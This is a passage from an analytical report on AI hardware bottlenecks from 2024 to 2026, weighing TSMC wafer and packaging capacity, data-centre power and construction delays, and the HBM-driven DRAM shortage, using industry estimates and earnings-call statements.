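Sold-out production is better evidence of unfilled orders. According to Epoch AI, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Buyers have no reason to fund production lines if they can simply order the parts. TSMC's chief executive also said repeatedly that the company's CoWoS packaging was sold out through 2025 and into 2026.

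Epoch AI's quarterly estimates help to date the shift in the main bottleneck from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew linearly between the year-end figures, so its estimate of capacity rose by almost a fifth from the first quarter of 2025 to the second. The fall from 99% to 83% therefore implies that the designers used about the same number of wafers in both quarters. If packaging had still been limiting production, they should have used the new capacity straight away. Because they didn't, the estimates suggest that they were short of something else, most likely memory.

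However, demand for Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, also fell at that time, because the American government restricted its export in April 2025. Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, and some of the unused packaging capacity may have been capacity it no longer needed for them. The total also combines two kinds of CoWoS. Stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needed remained scarce. The evidence that packaging lines were full in the winter of 2024–25 is therefore stronger than the evidence for when they stopped limiting output.

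### Accelerators move to N3

Most accelerators sold in 2024 and 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) than the four AI designers combined.

That changed in 2026, when the main accelerator families moved to N3 at almost the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), describes the result as a shock to demand for N3 wafers. Nvidia was moving from Blackwell to Rubin, Google was greatly increasing production of its TPU v7, and Amazon was starting Trainium3. AMD already used N3 for its MI350 and planned to use it for parts of the MI400. The CPUs in Nvidia's new racks also needed N3, as did many of the switches and signal-processing chips that connect accelerators.

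Chiam and colleagues estimated that all these AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC does not publish wafer sales broken down by both process and customer, so outsiders cannot check those figures directly. The 86% partly reflects phone designers' existing plans to move to N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, so AI companies would not be taking all those wafers from phone makers that still wanted them.

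A share of output has the same weakness here as in Epoch AI's study, but Chiam and colleagues also forecast how busy the factories would be. They expected TSMC's N3 lines to run above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed the rating by running machines more productively and sending wafers to other factories for some steps. It would have little reason to do either if it had spare N3 capacity.

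### Why TSMC could not quickly make more N3 wafers

TSMC had run out of cleanroom space for N3 machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to take two years to add enough capacity to meet demand. They said that until then, one customer could get more wafers only if another gave some up.

In October 2026, TSMC told analysts that it usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level. It made an exception for N3, but the new factories will not add supply in 2026. One in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should begin volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona should follow in the third quarter, slightly earlier than planned. A factory in Japan and a second new one in Tainan are due in 2028.

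Until then, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to N3. This is faster than waiting for a new building, but it takes capacity from a process that also makes AI chips, including Blackwell. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N3 rose from 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue to 33%, while the 5-nanometre family fell from 33% to 28% and the company's total revenue grew by 16%. If wafers made up the same proportion of total revenue in both quarters, N3 sales rose by about 28% and 5-nanometre sales were almost flat. Higher prices may explain some of the N3 increase, but TSMC was probably producing considerably more N3 wafers before any of the new factories had opened.

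The shortage of space results from earlier investment decisions. Chiam and colleagues date the start of the AI building boom to late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025. In October 2025 the company expected to spend $40–42 billion that year, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In January 2026 TSMC budgeted $52–56 billion for the year, then raised this to $60–64 billion in July. Most of the extra spending will not produce wafers until 2027 or later.

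A foundry that had accepted every customer's forecast in 2023 could have built far too much capacity, though Chiam and colleagues say TSMC was caught "flat-footed". In July 2026, C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believed each customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If several chip designers each expect to win the same data-centre contract, for example, their honest forecasts will add up to more chips than the buyer needs. This has the same effect as double ordering, even if no customer orders more than it expects to sell.

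TSMC therefore checks customers' forecasts against the buildings and racks that will use the chips. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect American data-centre construction and power supplies. TSMC can use these checks to judge whether chips are likely to end up in storage, but not whether the data centres' owners will earn enough to keep buying.

### What phone makers' wafers could add

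Phones were the second-largest use of N3 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues noted that phone chip companies had placed orders expecting phone sales to grow slightly, but that expensive memory was raising phone prices and making a drop in sales of more than 10% more likely. If phone makers needed fewer chips, TSMC could sell the spare wafers to AI companies.

Moving phone wafers to AI chips could bring a useful but modest gain. Phones accounted for 437,000 N3 wafer starts in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5% of these to AI would produce about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. That many Rubins would fill about 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The TPU figure is close to the total of 310,000 TPU v7s that Epoch AI estimates were made for Google in the first quarter of 2026. Moving 25% of the phone wafers would yield about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million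 TPUs.

The 25% case implies between six and seven Rubin GPUs per wafer. A 12-inch wafer fits about 60 dies of the largest printable size, enough for 30 GPUs with two dies each, before losses to defects. The calculation therefore probably includes wafers for the CPUs and network chips that Rubin systems need.

Customers would also need packaging and memory for these chips, including 5.6 million HBM stacks for 0.7 million Rubins. Chiam and colleagues expected customers with extra wafers to quickly start looking for HBM. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

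TSMC's later results do not show a large shift of wafers away from phone chips. Its smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose 10% in the third. New phone chips made on N2 may explain the increase, so N3 wafers could still have moved to AI customers.

### Is packaging still a limit?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as tight but easing and called wafer production the dominant bottleneck. Four months later, when an analyst asked about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

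These accounts are easier to reconcile if TSMC expands packaging and wafer production together. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build CoWoS lines that it cannot supply with wafers. If it plans well, packaging and wafers will limit output at about the same number of accelerators. The packaging shortage could then have eased since early 2025 and still have left almost no spare capacity.

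Wei's answer nevertheless suggests that packaging was scarcer than wafers for at least some products. He welcomed Intel's technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which it could do only if it had more wafers to sell. He may, however, have been thinking about later years, when the new factories will be open.

Packaging also has more alternatives than N3. Amazon and Google have adopted Intel's EMIB to differing degrees, and TSMC can send CoWoS work to outside contractors such as ASE and Amkor. In July TSMC was allocating 70% to 80% of its capital budget to advanced wafer processes and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask-making and other uses. This split is not evidence that wafers are scarcer than packaging, because a wafer factory costs far more than a packaging plant.

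### TSMC's results in October 2026

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, and its net profit set another record. The company forecast revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion for the fourth quarter and growth of about 44% for the year. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of revenue.

Gross margin is a poor measure of the shortage. TSMC's margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter even though demand still exceeded supply. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to higher shipments of N2 chips, which are less profitable while production is new. TSMC also chooses to charge less than scarcity would allow. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price rise and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He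 joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. Analysts who compare margins to find the scarcest component will therefore tend to underestimate the shortage of logic wafers.

Rising inventory also doesn't always mean a glut is starting. TSMC's inventory rose by seven days of sales in the second quarter, to 87 days, which the company attributed mainly to preparations for N2. It fell to 82 days in the third quarter as TSMC shipped more wafers.

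TSMC had about 20 factories under construction or being fitted out in October, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Analysts' forecasts for its capital expenditure in 2027 averaged $75 billion, and UBS expected $90 billion. But by the end of September, TSMC had spent only $40.6 billion of its $60–64 billion budget for 2026. To reach even the bottom of that range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the final quarter, 40% more than in the third. A shortfall could result from scarce equipment rather than weaker demand. TSMC had said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

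TSMC also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for limits on customers' money and electricity, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* for the Korean news site iNews24. Wei sounded less certain in 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He said TSMC was adding capacity while customers kept raising their requests, so he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

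N2 should relieve some of the pressure on N3, because each phone chip that moves to N2 frees N3 capacity for other chips. N2 began high-volume production in late 2025 and made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects to more than double annual N2 capacity in 2027. But AI chip designers want N2 as well, and AMD is using it for the main computing dies of the MI400.

### How few suppliers there are

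Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares suppliers' market shares using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |
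| CoWoS-type packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| HBM | Largest maker, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three largest companies, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Leading-edge logic production | Taiwan, 92% | Not available |
| AI accelerators | One company, about 86% | Not available |

The packaging score is 0.9 squared, multiplied by 10,000. It leaves out the suppliers of the remaining 10%, so the true score is slightly higher. The logic figure is a country's share, which is more useful for judging the risk from an earthquake or a blockade than competition between companies.

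A high concentration score does not prove scarcity, because ASML would score 10,000 even if it had a warehouse full of unsold machines. Akimitsu also cites economists' warnings that a high score can result from an efficient company winning customers, so the score alone does not show that the company is abusing its position.

The scores help explain why shortages are hard to fix. Packaging cost the four designers $8.3 billion in 2025, so doubling its price would have raised their component costs by only about 16%. They could have afforded the increase, but no other supplier had enough capacity to sell them. When one company makes 90% of a component, its investment plans largely determine how much the industry can buy for the next few years.

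Customers cannot quickly take their designs elsewhere either. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to choose a new manufacturing process, test it, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Samsung has nevertheless won orders from Tesla, and some TSMC customers have been talking to Intel. TSMC is also looking for capacity outside its own factories. In October 2026 it was discussing using Terafab, a chip-factory project that Tesla and SpaceX started, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate the plant.

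## The rival claim that power and buildings are the limit, 2024 to 2026

TSMC inspects data-centre sites because it worries that its customers will buy accelerators they cannot use. Many people in the industry think customers were already doing so by 2025. They think the supply of electricity and finished buildings limited how fast AI construction could proceed, and that more chips would only have added to the stock in storage.

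### Microsoft's unplugged chips

The best-known evidence comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on a podcast with Sam Altman of OpenAI in late 2025. TechRadar quotes him as saying he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said he was short of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers, not chips. A chief executive has little reason to invent such an embarrassing problem, but Nadella gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft had a few racks in storage or enough to fill a data-centre campus.

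Nadella's remark is weaker evidence of an electricity shortage. Earlier in 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft had stopped constructing buildings at several large American campuses and had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. It said these sites already had power and all the necessary approvals. SemiAnalysis expected the freeze to reduce Microsoft's capacity in 2025 and 2026, so Microsoft's own decision probably caused at least part of the shortage Nadella described.

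### Why power takes years to arrive

A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines, substations and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build more. The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage, switchgear to control the current and chillers to remove the heat.

The research firm Gartner (2026) said in June that power availability was now constraining AI capacity. It expected the power demand of all data centres, including those not used for AI, to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 132 in 2026. Gartner also forecast that data centres would consume 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average of about 64 gigawatts. The 132 gigawatts is therefore probably closer to peak demand, which utilities must be able to supply.

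Ben Hertz-Shargel of the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) that utilities could not build lines or power stations fast enough for the new data centres. Developers added 25 gigawatts of projects to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half the previous quarter's total. Most projects at that stage are years from opening, so the drop is better evidence about constraints on construction in the late 2020s than in 2026.

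Equipment is scarce too. Tom's Hardware, summarising an April 2026 Bloomberg article, reported that shortages of power equipment, much of it from China, were slowing American projects. Enterprise DNA, which repeats press reports, puts the wait for some power components at up to five years. Electrical equipment may make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, but one late item can delay the whole site. Utilities are competing for the same equipment. Transformers and chillers are manufactured parts with their own lead times, so shortages of them are also component shortages, and the disagreement over whether parts or power is the limit is partly about labels.

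Some developers avoid the grid by generating electricity on site. Data Center Frontier's *The Trillion-Dollar AIDC Boom Gets Real* (2026) describes an April presentation in which analysts at the research firm Omdia said that large grid allocations were increasingly hard to secure and that gas engines and turbines were the main alternative. Most generators cannot follow a data centre's changing load closely, so these sites also need batteries. Omdia expected suppliers to deliver 15 to 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries for data centres in 2026.

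Problems with on-site power have delayed Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in New Mexico. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the delay through regulators' files. The original plan had two gas-fired power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons. The application for the other listed two turbine models "depending on availability for purchase", when buyers were waiting years for turbines. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power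 in 2029.

Oracle disagrees. In October 张 reported that the campus was still due to open in 2028 and that Oracle described it as on schedule. But Oracle had reportedly sent the developer a force majeure notice, which would preserve its right to delay payments if the site opened late. The disputed permits cover the power plant, not the data centre next to it, so builders could finish the halls long before there is electricity to run them.

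### How much construction is late

The most widely repeated estimate comes from Sightline Climate, a data firm. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. According to Latitude Media, Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's large projects to run late, and a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get their power. In 2025, 26% of projects missed their dates.

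Headlines later turned this into a claim that companies had delayed or cancelled half of American data centres. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. It also said that developers who had signed power and equipment contracts early were opening sites quickly, and that 2026 was on course to beat 2025's record for new capacity.

Other estimates differ. The bank Jefferies told The Register that builders had started work on half of the American capacity due in 2026. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast in October that more than 50 gigawatts of capacity would open worldwide in 2027.

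| Source | Covers | Due to open | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude Media, from Sightline | World, 2026 | 16 GW | 5 GW |
| Digital Watch, from Sightline | US, 2026 | 12 GW | About a third |
| The Register, from Jefferies | US, 2026 | 24 GW | 12 GW |
| Enterprise DNA | US, 2027 | 21.5 GW | 6.3 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World, 2027 | Over 50 GW | Over 24 GW at an advanced stage |

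Jefferies counted more than twice as much American construction for 2026 as Sightline counted worldwide. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who use satellite images, say two cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They think Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers without customers, finance or equipment. A project can take more than four years from buying land to opening, so a newcomer that announced in 2025 that it would open a site in 2026 was unlikely to open on time.

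*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, describes findings by Currence, an energy-data firm, that 16 gigawatts were due, with 5 under construction and 11 showing no visible progress. Sightline had published the same figures five months earlier. The figures should have changed since then as builders started and finished sites, so they probably share a source, and Currence's should not count as independent confirmation of Sightline's estimate.

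SemiAnalysis, which published the rebuttal, sells the forecasts it was defending. Its estimate of the capacity that cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months, but a steady forecast can still be wrong. Its evidence for 2027 is stronger, because most of the 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage already had cooling and electrical equipment installed outside the buildings. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts to open that year. Reports of slow progress also continued. In June the Wall Street Journal found that work had not begun on about 60% of the American data centres due in 2027, according to TechNews 科技新報's *電力爆危機 美規劃明年落成的資料中心 6 成未開工* (2026).

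Queues for grid connections are an even less reliable measure than announcements. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85. Developers can apply before they have a customer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there as "phantom". Speculative requests slowed after Texas began asking applicants for a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that they controlled their sites. The research on double ordering would predict this slowdown, because applicants now had to commit themselves.

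### The chip makers' reply

In January 2026 TSMC's C. C. Wei addressed the power problem in response to an analyst's question. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes his answer. Wei said he had asked one of his "customers' customers", a cloud company, about electricity. The company replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei said he had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

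This account comes from one unnamed buyer. Five or six years earlier, in 2020 or 2021, ChatGPT had not been released, so the company is very unlikely to have planned for all the capacity it wanted in 2026. A large cloud company with land and old agreements with utilities may well have had enough power, while newer competitors did not.

SK hynix made a similar argument in October. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, cited market researchers' forecast that the power capacity secured by the world's cloud companies would grow by more than 100% in 2027. Kim expected that the DRAM industry could meet demand growth of only about 25%. If both forecasts are right, memory supply will quickly fall behind power capacity. However, growth rates don't show which was scarcer to begin with, and a company that has secured power still has to build the site that uses it.

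Both companies have an interest in this view, because an investor who believes accelerators are piling up in warehouses will expect orders for wafers and memory to fall. Wei's answer also worked against TSMC's interests, because it gave customers a reason to look for another foundry. Stratechery used his answer to argue that cloud companies should help Samsung or Intel become real competitors.

Stratechery also cites statements by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta in late 2025 that demand for computing exceeded what they could supply, and blames TSMC for the shortfall. But the companies would say the same if they were short of buildings. Microsoft's chief executive said at about the same time that he had chips he could not plug in.

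### How both sides can be right

Suppose, with invented figures, that one company has 30,000 accelerators and powered halls for 50,000, while another has 50,000 accelerators and halls for 30,000. Each can run only 30,000. The first company's chief executive will truthfully name chips as the bottleneck, and the second's will name buildings. Together they have 80,000 accelerators and room for 80,000, so an analyst who compared the totals would see no mismatch, even though only 60,000 are running. The second company could rent space from the first, but the halls may be in the wrong place or have the wrong cooling for its racks.

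The limit also differs between countries. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese cloud companies were cutting their orders for solid-state drives, partly because they could not get enough GPUs. Unlike Project Jupiter, which could not have used more GPUs, these companies would have gained little from more electricity.

A late building can become the limit for a few months. Nebius, an AI cloud company, had promised 100 megawatts at a New Jersey site by the end of 2025. By mid-December only about 25 were running, partly because engineers were still installing chillers. A Rubin site needs 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the missing 75 megawatts would have powered about 30,000 GPUs. A company that had timed its purchases to the original schedule would have had to store them, even if it had struggled to get chips the year before.

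Analysts at SemiAnalysis have disagreed about when the main constraint shifts from data centres and power to chips. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that data-centre power had been one of the earlier constraints and that the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that memory and logic might become the main constraint in 2027–28, which implies that they still ranked data centres and power first.

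### Chips in storage or halls without servers

If buildings are the limit, accelerators should accumulate in storage, whereas a chip shortage should leave halls that have power and cooling but no servers. Cloud companies don't publish how many accelerators they have in storage or how many halls are waiting for servers. Nvidia's inventory is a poor substitute for the first figure because it leaves out accelerators that customers have bought but not installed.

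The best public data on buildings are vacancy rates. The property firm CBRE put vacancy in the main North American markets at 1.4% of 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 (Vincent 2026, in *CBRE*). That left about 150 megawatts vacant, enough for some 60,000 Rubin GPUs. Customers had also leased more than 80% of the space under construction. Cawley (2026) reports in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* that in late November tenants were still taking new space as soon as builders finished it.

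These figures are strong evidence against a glut of buildings, but CBRE counts space as vacant only if nobody has leased it. A tenant can lease a finished hall and then wait months for accelerators, and the hall would still count as occupied. Vacancy can therefore be low even when chips are short.

The most specific public claim about accelerators comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. In August 2026 he wrote that about 15 gigawatts of the AI computing equipment produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year. He blamed the work of building transformers, wiring, cooling and networks, as well as finding power, in the post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026). Musk called this a "consensus estimate" but named no forecasters. Fifteen gigawatts equals six million Rubin GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each.

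Much of that could be the normal delay between making an accelerator and running it. If factories made 60 gigawatts of accelerators in 2027 at a steady rate, and each took three months to ship, install and test, 15 gigawatts would be waiting at the end of the year even if every building opened on time. The figure would indicate a shortage of buildings only if the wait were longer than usual.

Musk returned to the subject on 21 November, after the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that GPU rental prices were rising and memory makers had nearly sold out through 2029. *Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk agreed demand was strong but said it was "incredibly hard" to get so much equipment powered, cooled and working reliably. He warned that delays of even a few months between paying for computers and earning money from them would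 require hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

The arithmetic is plausible if the delay is very widespread. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are forecast to spend more than $650 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. If that grew by 60% in 2027, the rate Kim cited for cloud companies worldwide, they would spend about $87 billion a month, and a three-month delay to everything would tie up $260 billion. The same delay to only a quarter of the spending would tie up $65 billion. Either way, late buildings could eventually reduce chip orders, because a company short of cash cannot pay for the next delivery.

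### Why the largest training runs can keep growing

The International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that neither energy nor chip supply was likely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. These runs, the computations that produce the largest models, are a small part of what data centres do. A one-gigawatt campus could hold 400,000 Rubin GPUs and would account for less than 1% of the data-centre power demand that Gartner expected for 2026.

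A company short of chips or electricity can give its largest training run priority and make customers or smaller projects wait. This does not increase total construction, which already includes the capacity for all of those uses. The largest run could therefore double in size in a year when the industry built far fewer data centres than it wanted.

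## How AI demand caused a memory shortage, 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2024, DRAM makers held three to four months of unsold stock. By October 2025 they had a month's worth at most, and over the following year the contract price of ordinary DRAM roughly quadrupled. AI accelerators use HBM, which few other buyers want, but HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers and factory space, so the shortage spread to phones, PCs and even old types of memory that AI servers do not use.

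### From DRAM wafer to HBM stack

To make HBM, a manufacturer starts by making DRAM chips on a wafer, much as it would for a laptop. It also etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power through the stack. The manufacturer grinds the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts out the chips and stacks eight, 12 or 16 of them, bonding each to the one below. A base chip at the bottom passes data between the stack and the accelerator. For HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, SK Hynix buys base chips from TSMC, while Samsung and Micron make their own.

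HBM is fast because it has many connections. An ordinary memory module exchanges data with the processor over 64 wires, while an HBM4 stack uses 2,048, twice as many as the previous generation. The connections and their circuits take up room that could hold memory cells, so an HBM chip stores fewer bits than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same size.

Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can make a 12-layer stack unusable even if the other 11 work. If each layer had a 98% chance of working after bonding (an invented figure), all the layers would work in 0.98⁸ = 85% of eight-layer stacks, 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks. Manufacturers reduce these losses by testing chips before stacking them and including spare connections.

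A working stack must also reach the speed Nvidia wanted for Rubin, about 11 gigabits per second per connection. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that Micron was having the most trouble with this. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron's Manish Bhatia was more positive in June, saying that shipments for Rubin had begun in March and that yields were ahead of expectations. Both accounts could be true, since Micron may have beaten its own forecast and still been behind its rivals.

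### What HBM costs in ordinary memory

The effects of lower density and extra losses multiply. For example, again with invented figures, if HBM needs twice the chip area per bit and only two-thirds as many of its bits survive production, each usable bit takes 2 ÷ ⅔ = 3 times as much wafer area.

Chiam and colleagues likewise estimated a ratio of about three for the industry. They expected it to approach four as manufacturers moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Bhatia also put it at more than three and said it was increasing with each generation.

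Take a factory that makes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM, and call the memory on each wafer one unit. If the factory moves 20 wafers to HBM at three to one, it makes

80 + 20 ÷ 3 = 86.7 units.

The supply of ordinary memory has fallen by 20%. At a ratio of three to one, total output has fallen by 13.3%, although the factory processes as many wafers as before. At four to one, total output is 85 units. To make as many bits as it did before the switch, the factory would need to add about 13 wafers at three to one, or 15 at four to one.

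In this example, HBM uses 20% of the wafers but provides less than 8% of the bits, so its share of bits understates its effect on the market. Chiam and colleagues' demand figures for 2026 imply that HBM was about 9% of all DRAM bits. If HBM used three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it would have needed about 22% to 28% of the wafers.

### Memory makers run down their stock

Memory makers lost so much money in 2023 that they were reluctant to build new factories in 2024, when they still had plenty of stock. DRAM suppliers held an average of 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, three to eight weeks in July 2025 and two to four weeks that October, according to TrendForce estimates cited in Reuters' late-2025 investigation *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*.

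If weekly sales had stayed level, a fall in stock from about 15 weeks of sales to three over ten months would mean that more than a quarter of the DRAM shipped in that time came from stock. The true share was probably lower, because rising sales also reduce the number of weeks a given stock will last. Even so, production seems to have fallen well short of sales for months before the steepest price rises, while shipments from stock hid the shortfall.

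Suppliers were also phasing out older products. Competition from Chinese companies such as ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had made cheap DRAM less attractive, so Samsung and SK Hynix sped up their shift to HBM and other profitable types. In May 2024 Samsung told customers that it would stop making one kind of DDR4, an older generation of DRAM, in 2025. Micron announced a similar withdrawal in June 2025. But companies were starting to replace ageing servers and PCs, and phones were selling better than expected. Samsung then decided to keep making DDR4 for longer.

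By then memory makers had little room to expand. Evertiq's *Memory industry to maintain cautious capex in 2026* (2025) gives TrendForce's figures for planned DRAM investment in 2026: $20.5 billion at SK Hynix, $20 billion at Samsung and $13.5 billion at Micron. These were increases of 11% to 23%, but much of the money was for HBM equipment and newer manufacturing processes. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough cleanroom space to expand their production lines slightly. Micron had to wait for a factory in Idaho, which would not open before 2027. TrendForce expected the extra spending to add very little to memory supply in 2026.

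A memory executive told Reuters that companies feared new factories would stand idle if demand faded. The fear was reasonable after the glut of 2022–23, but it also made the next shortage more likely.

### AI servers need ordinary DRAM too

Each accelerator was also using more HBM. Chiam and colleagues say Nvidia raised the amount per accelerator by 50% between Blackwell and its successors, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. AMD planned a similar increase from the MI350 to the MI400, and Amazon's Trainium3 uses stacks of 12 chips, up from eight in its predecessor. HBM demand would therefore have grown quickly even if the number of accelerators had not.

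The CPUs beside the accelerators need memory as well. Each CPU in Nvidia's Rubin rack can have 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as in the previous generation. The rack's 36 CPUs would then have about 55,000 gigabytes in total, while its 72 GPUs, at 288 gigabytes each, have about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM. Because HBM uses three times as much wafer per gigabyte, the GPUs' memory takes as much wafer as about 62,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Counting only HBM therefore leaves out almost half of the DRAM manufacturing capacity the rack requires.

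Cloud companies then began buying more servers without accelerators. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes this to the growing use of trained models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, run software and search files as well as calling a model, and conventional CPUs do much of that work. Cloud companies had mostly been buying HBM, low-power DRAM and the largest server modules, but in late 2025 they started buying server modules of many sizes, which put them in direct competition with ordinary businesses.

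In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two Reuters sources. OpenAI signed preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix that could require 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said this was about twice the world's HBM production at the time.

Cisco's experience is a reason to be wary of such figures. Open-ended orders do not show how much customers will use, and preliminary deals may never become orders. Hoarding did occur at the margins of the market. A trader in Beijing told Reuters she had set aside 20,000 DDR4 products, hoping prices would rise, and shops in Tokyo limited purchases to discourage stockpiling.

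Larger customers built up stocks too. The laptop maker ASUS said in November 2025 that it had about four months of inventory, including memory. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (July 2026) reported that PC makers had bought solid-state drives aggressively in the first half of the year, and forecast that server customers would build up stocks of DRAM in the second half. Some of the memory missing from suppliers' warehouses had therefore moved to their customers'. Nobody has published a total for customers' stocks, so the proportion of demand that came from stockpiling is unknown.

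### Contract prices, October 2025 to September 2026

TrendForce forecasts memory contract prices each quarter and sometimes revises the forecast while buyers and suppliers are still negotiating. It badly underestimated the start of the rise. *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast price increase for the last quarter of 2025 from 8–13% to 18–23% and described a further increase as likely. Three months later, *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%.

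For the second quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) expected suppliers to concentrate on products whose prices had lagged. The table gives TrendForce's latest forecast for each quarter alongside total DRAM revenue. The 2026 revenue figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), both based on TrendForce's data.

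| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM, rise on previous quarter | NAND flash, rise on previous quarter | DRAM revenue, including HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
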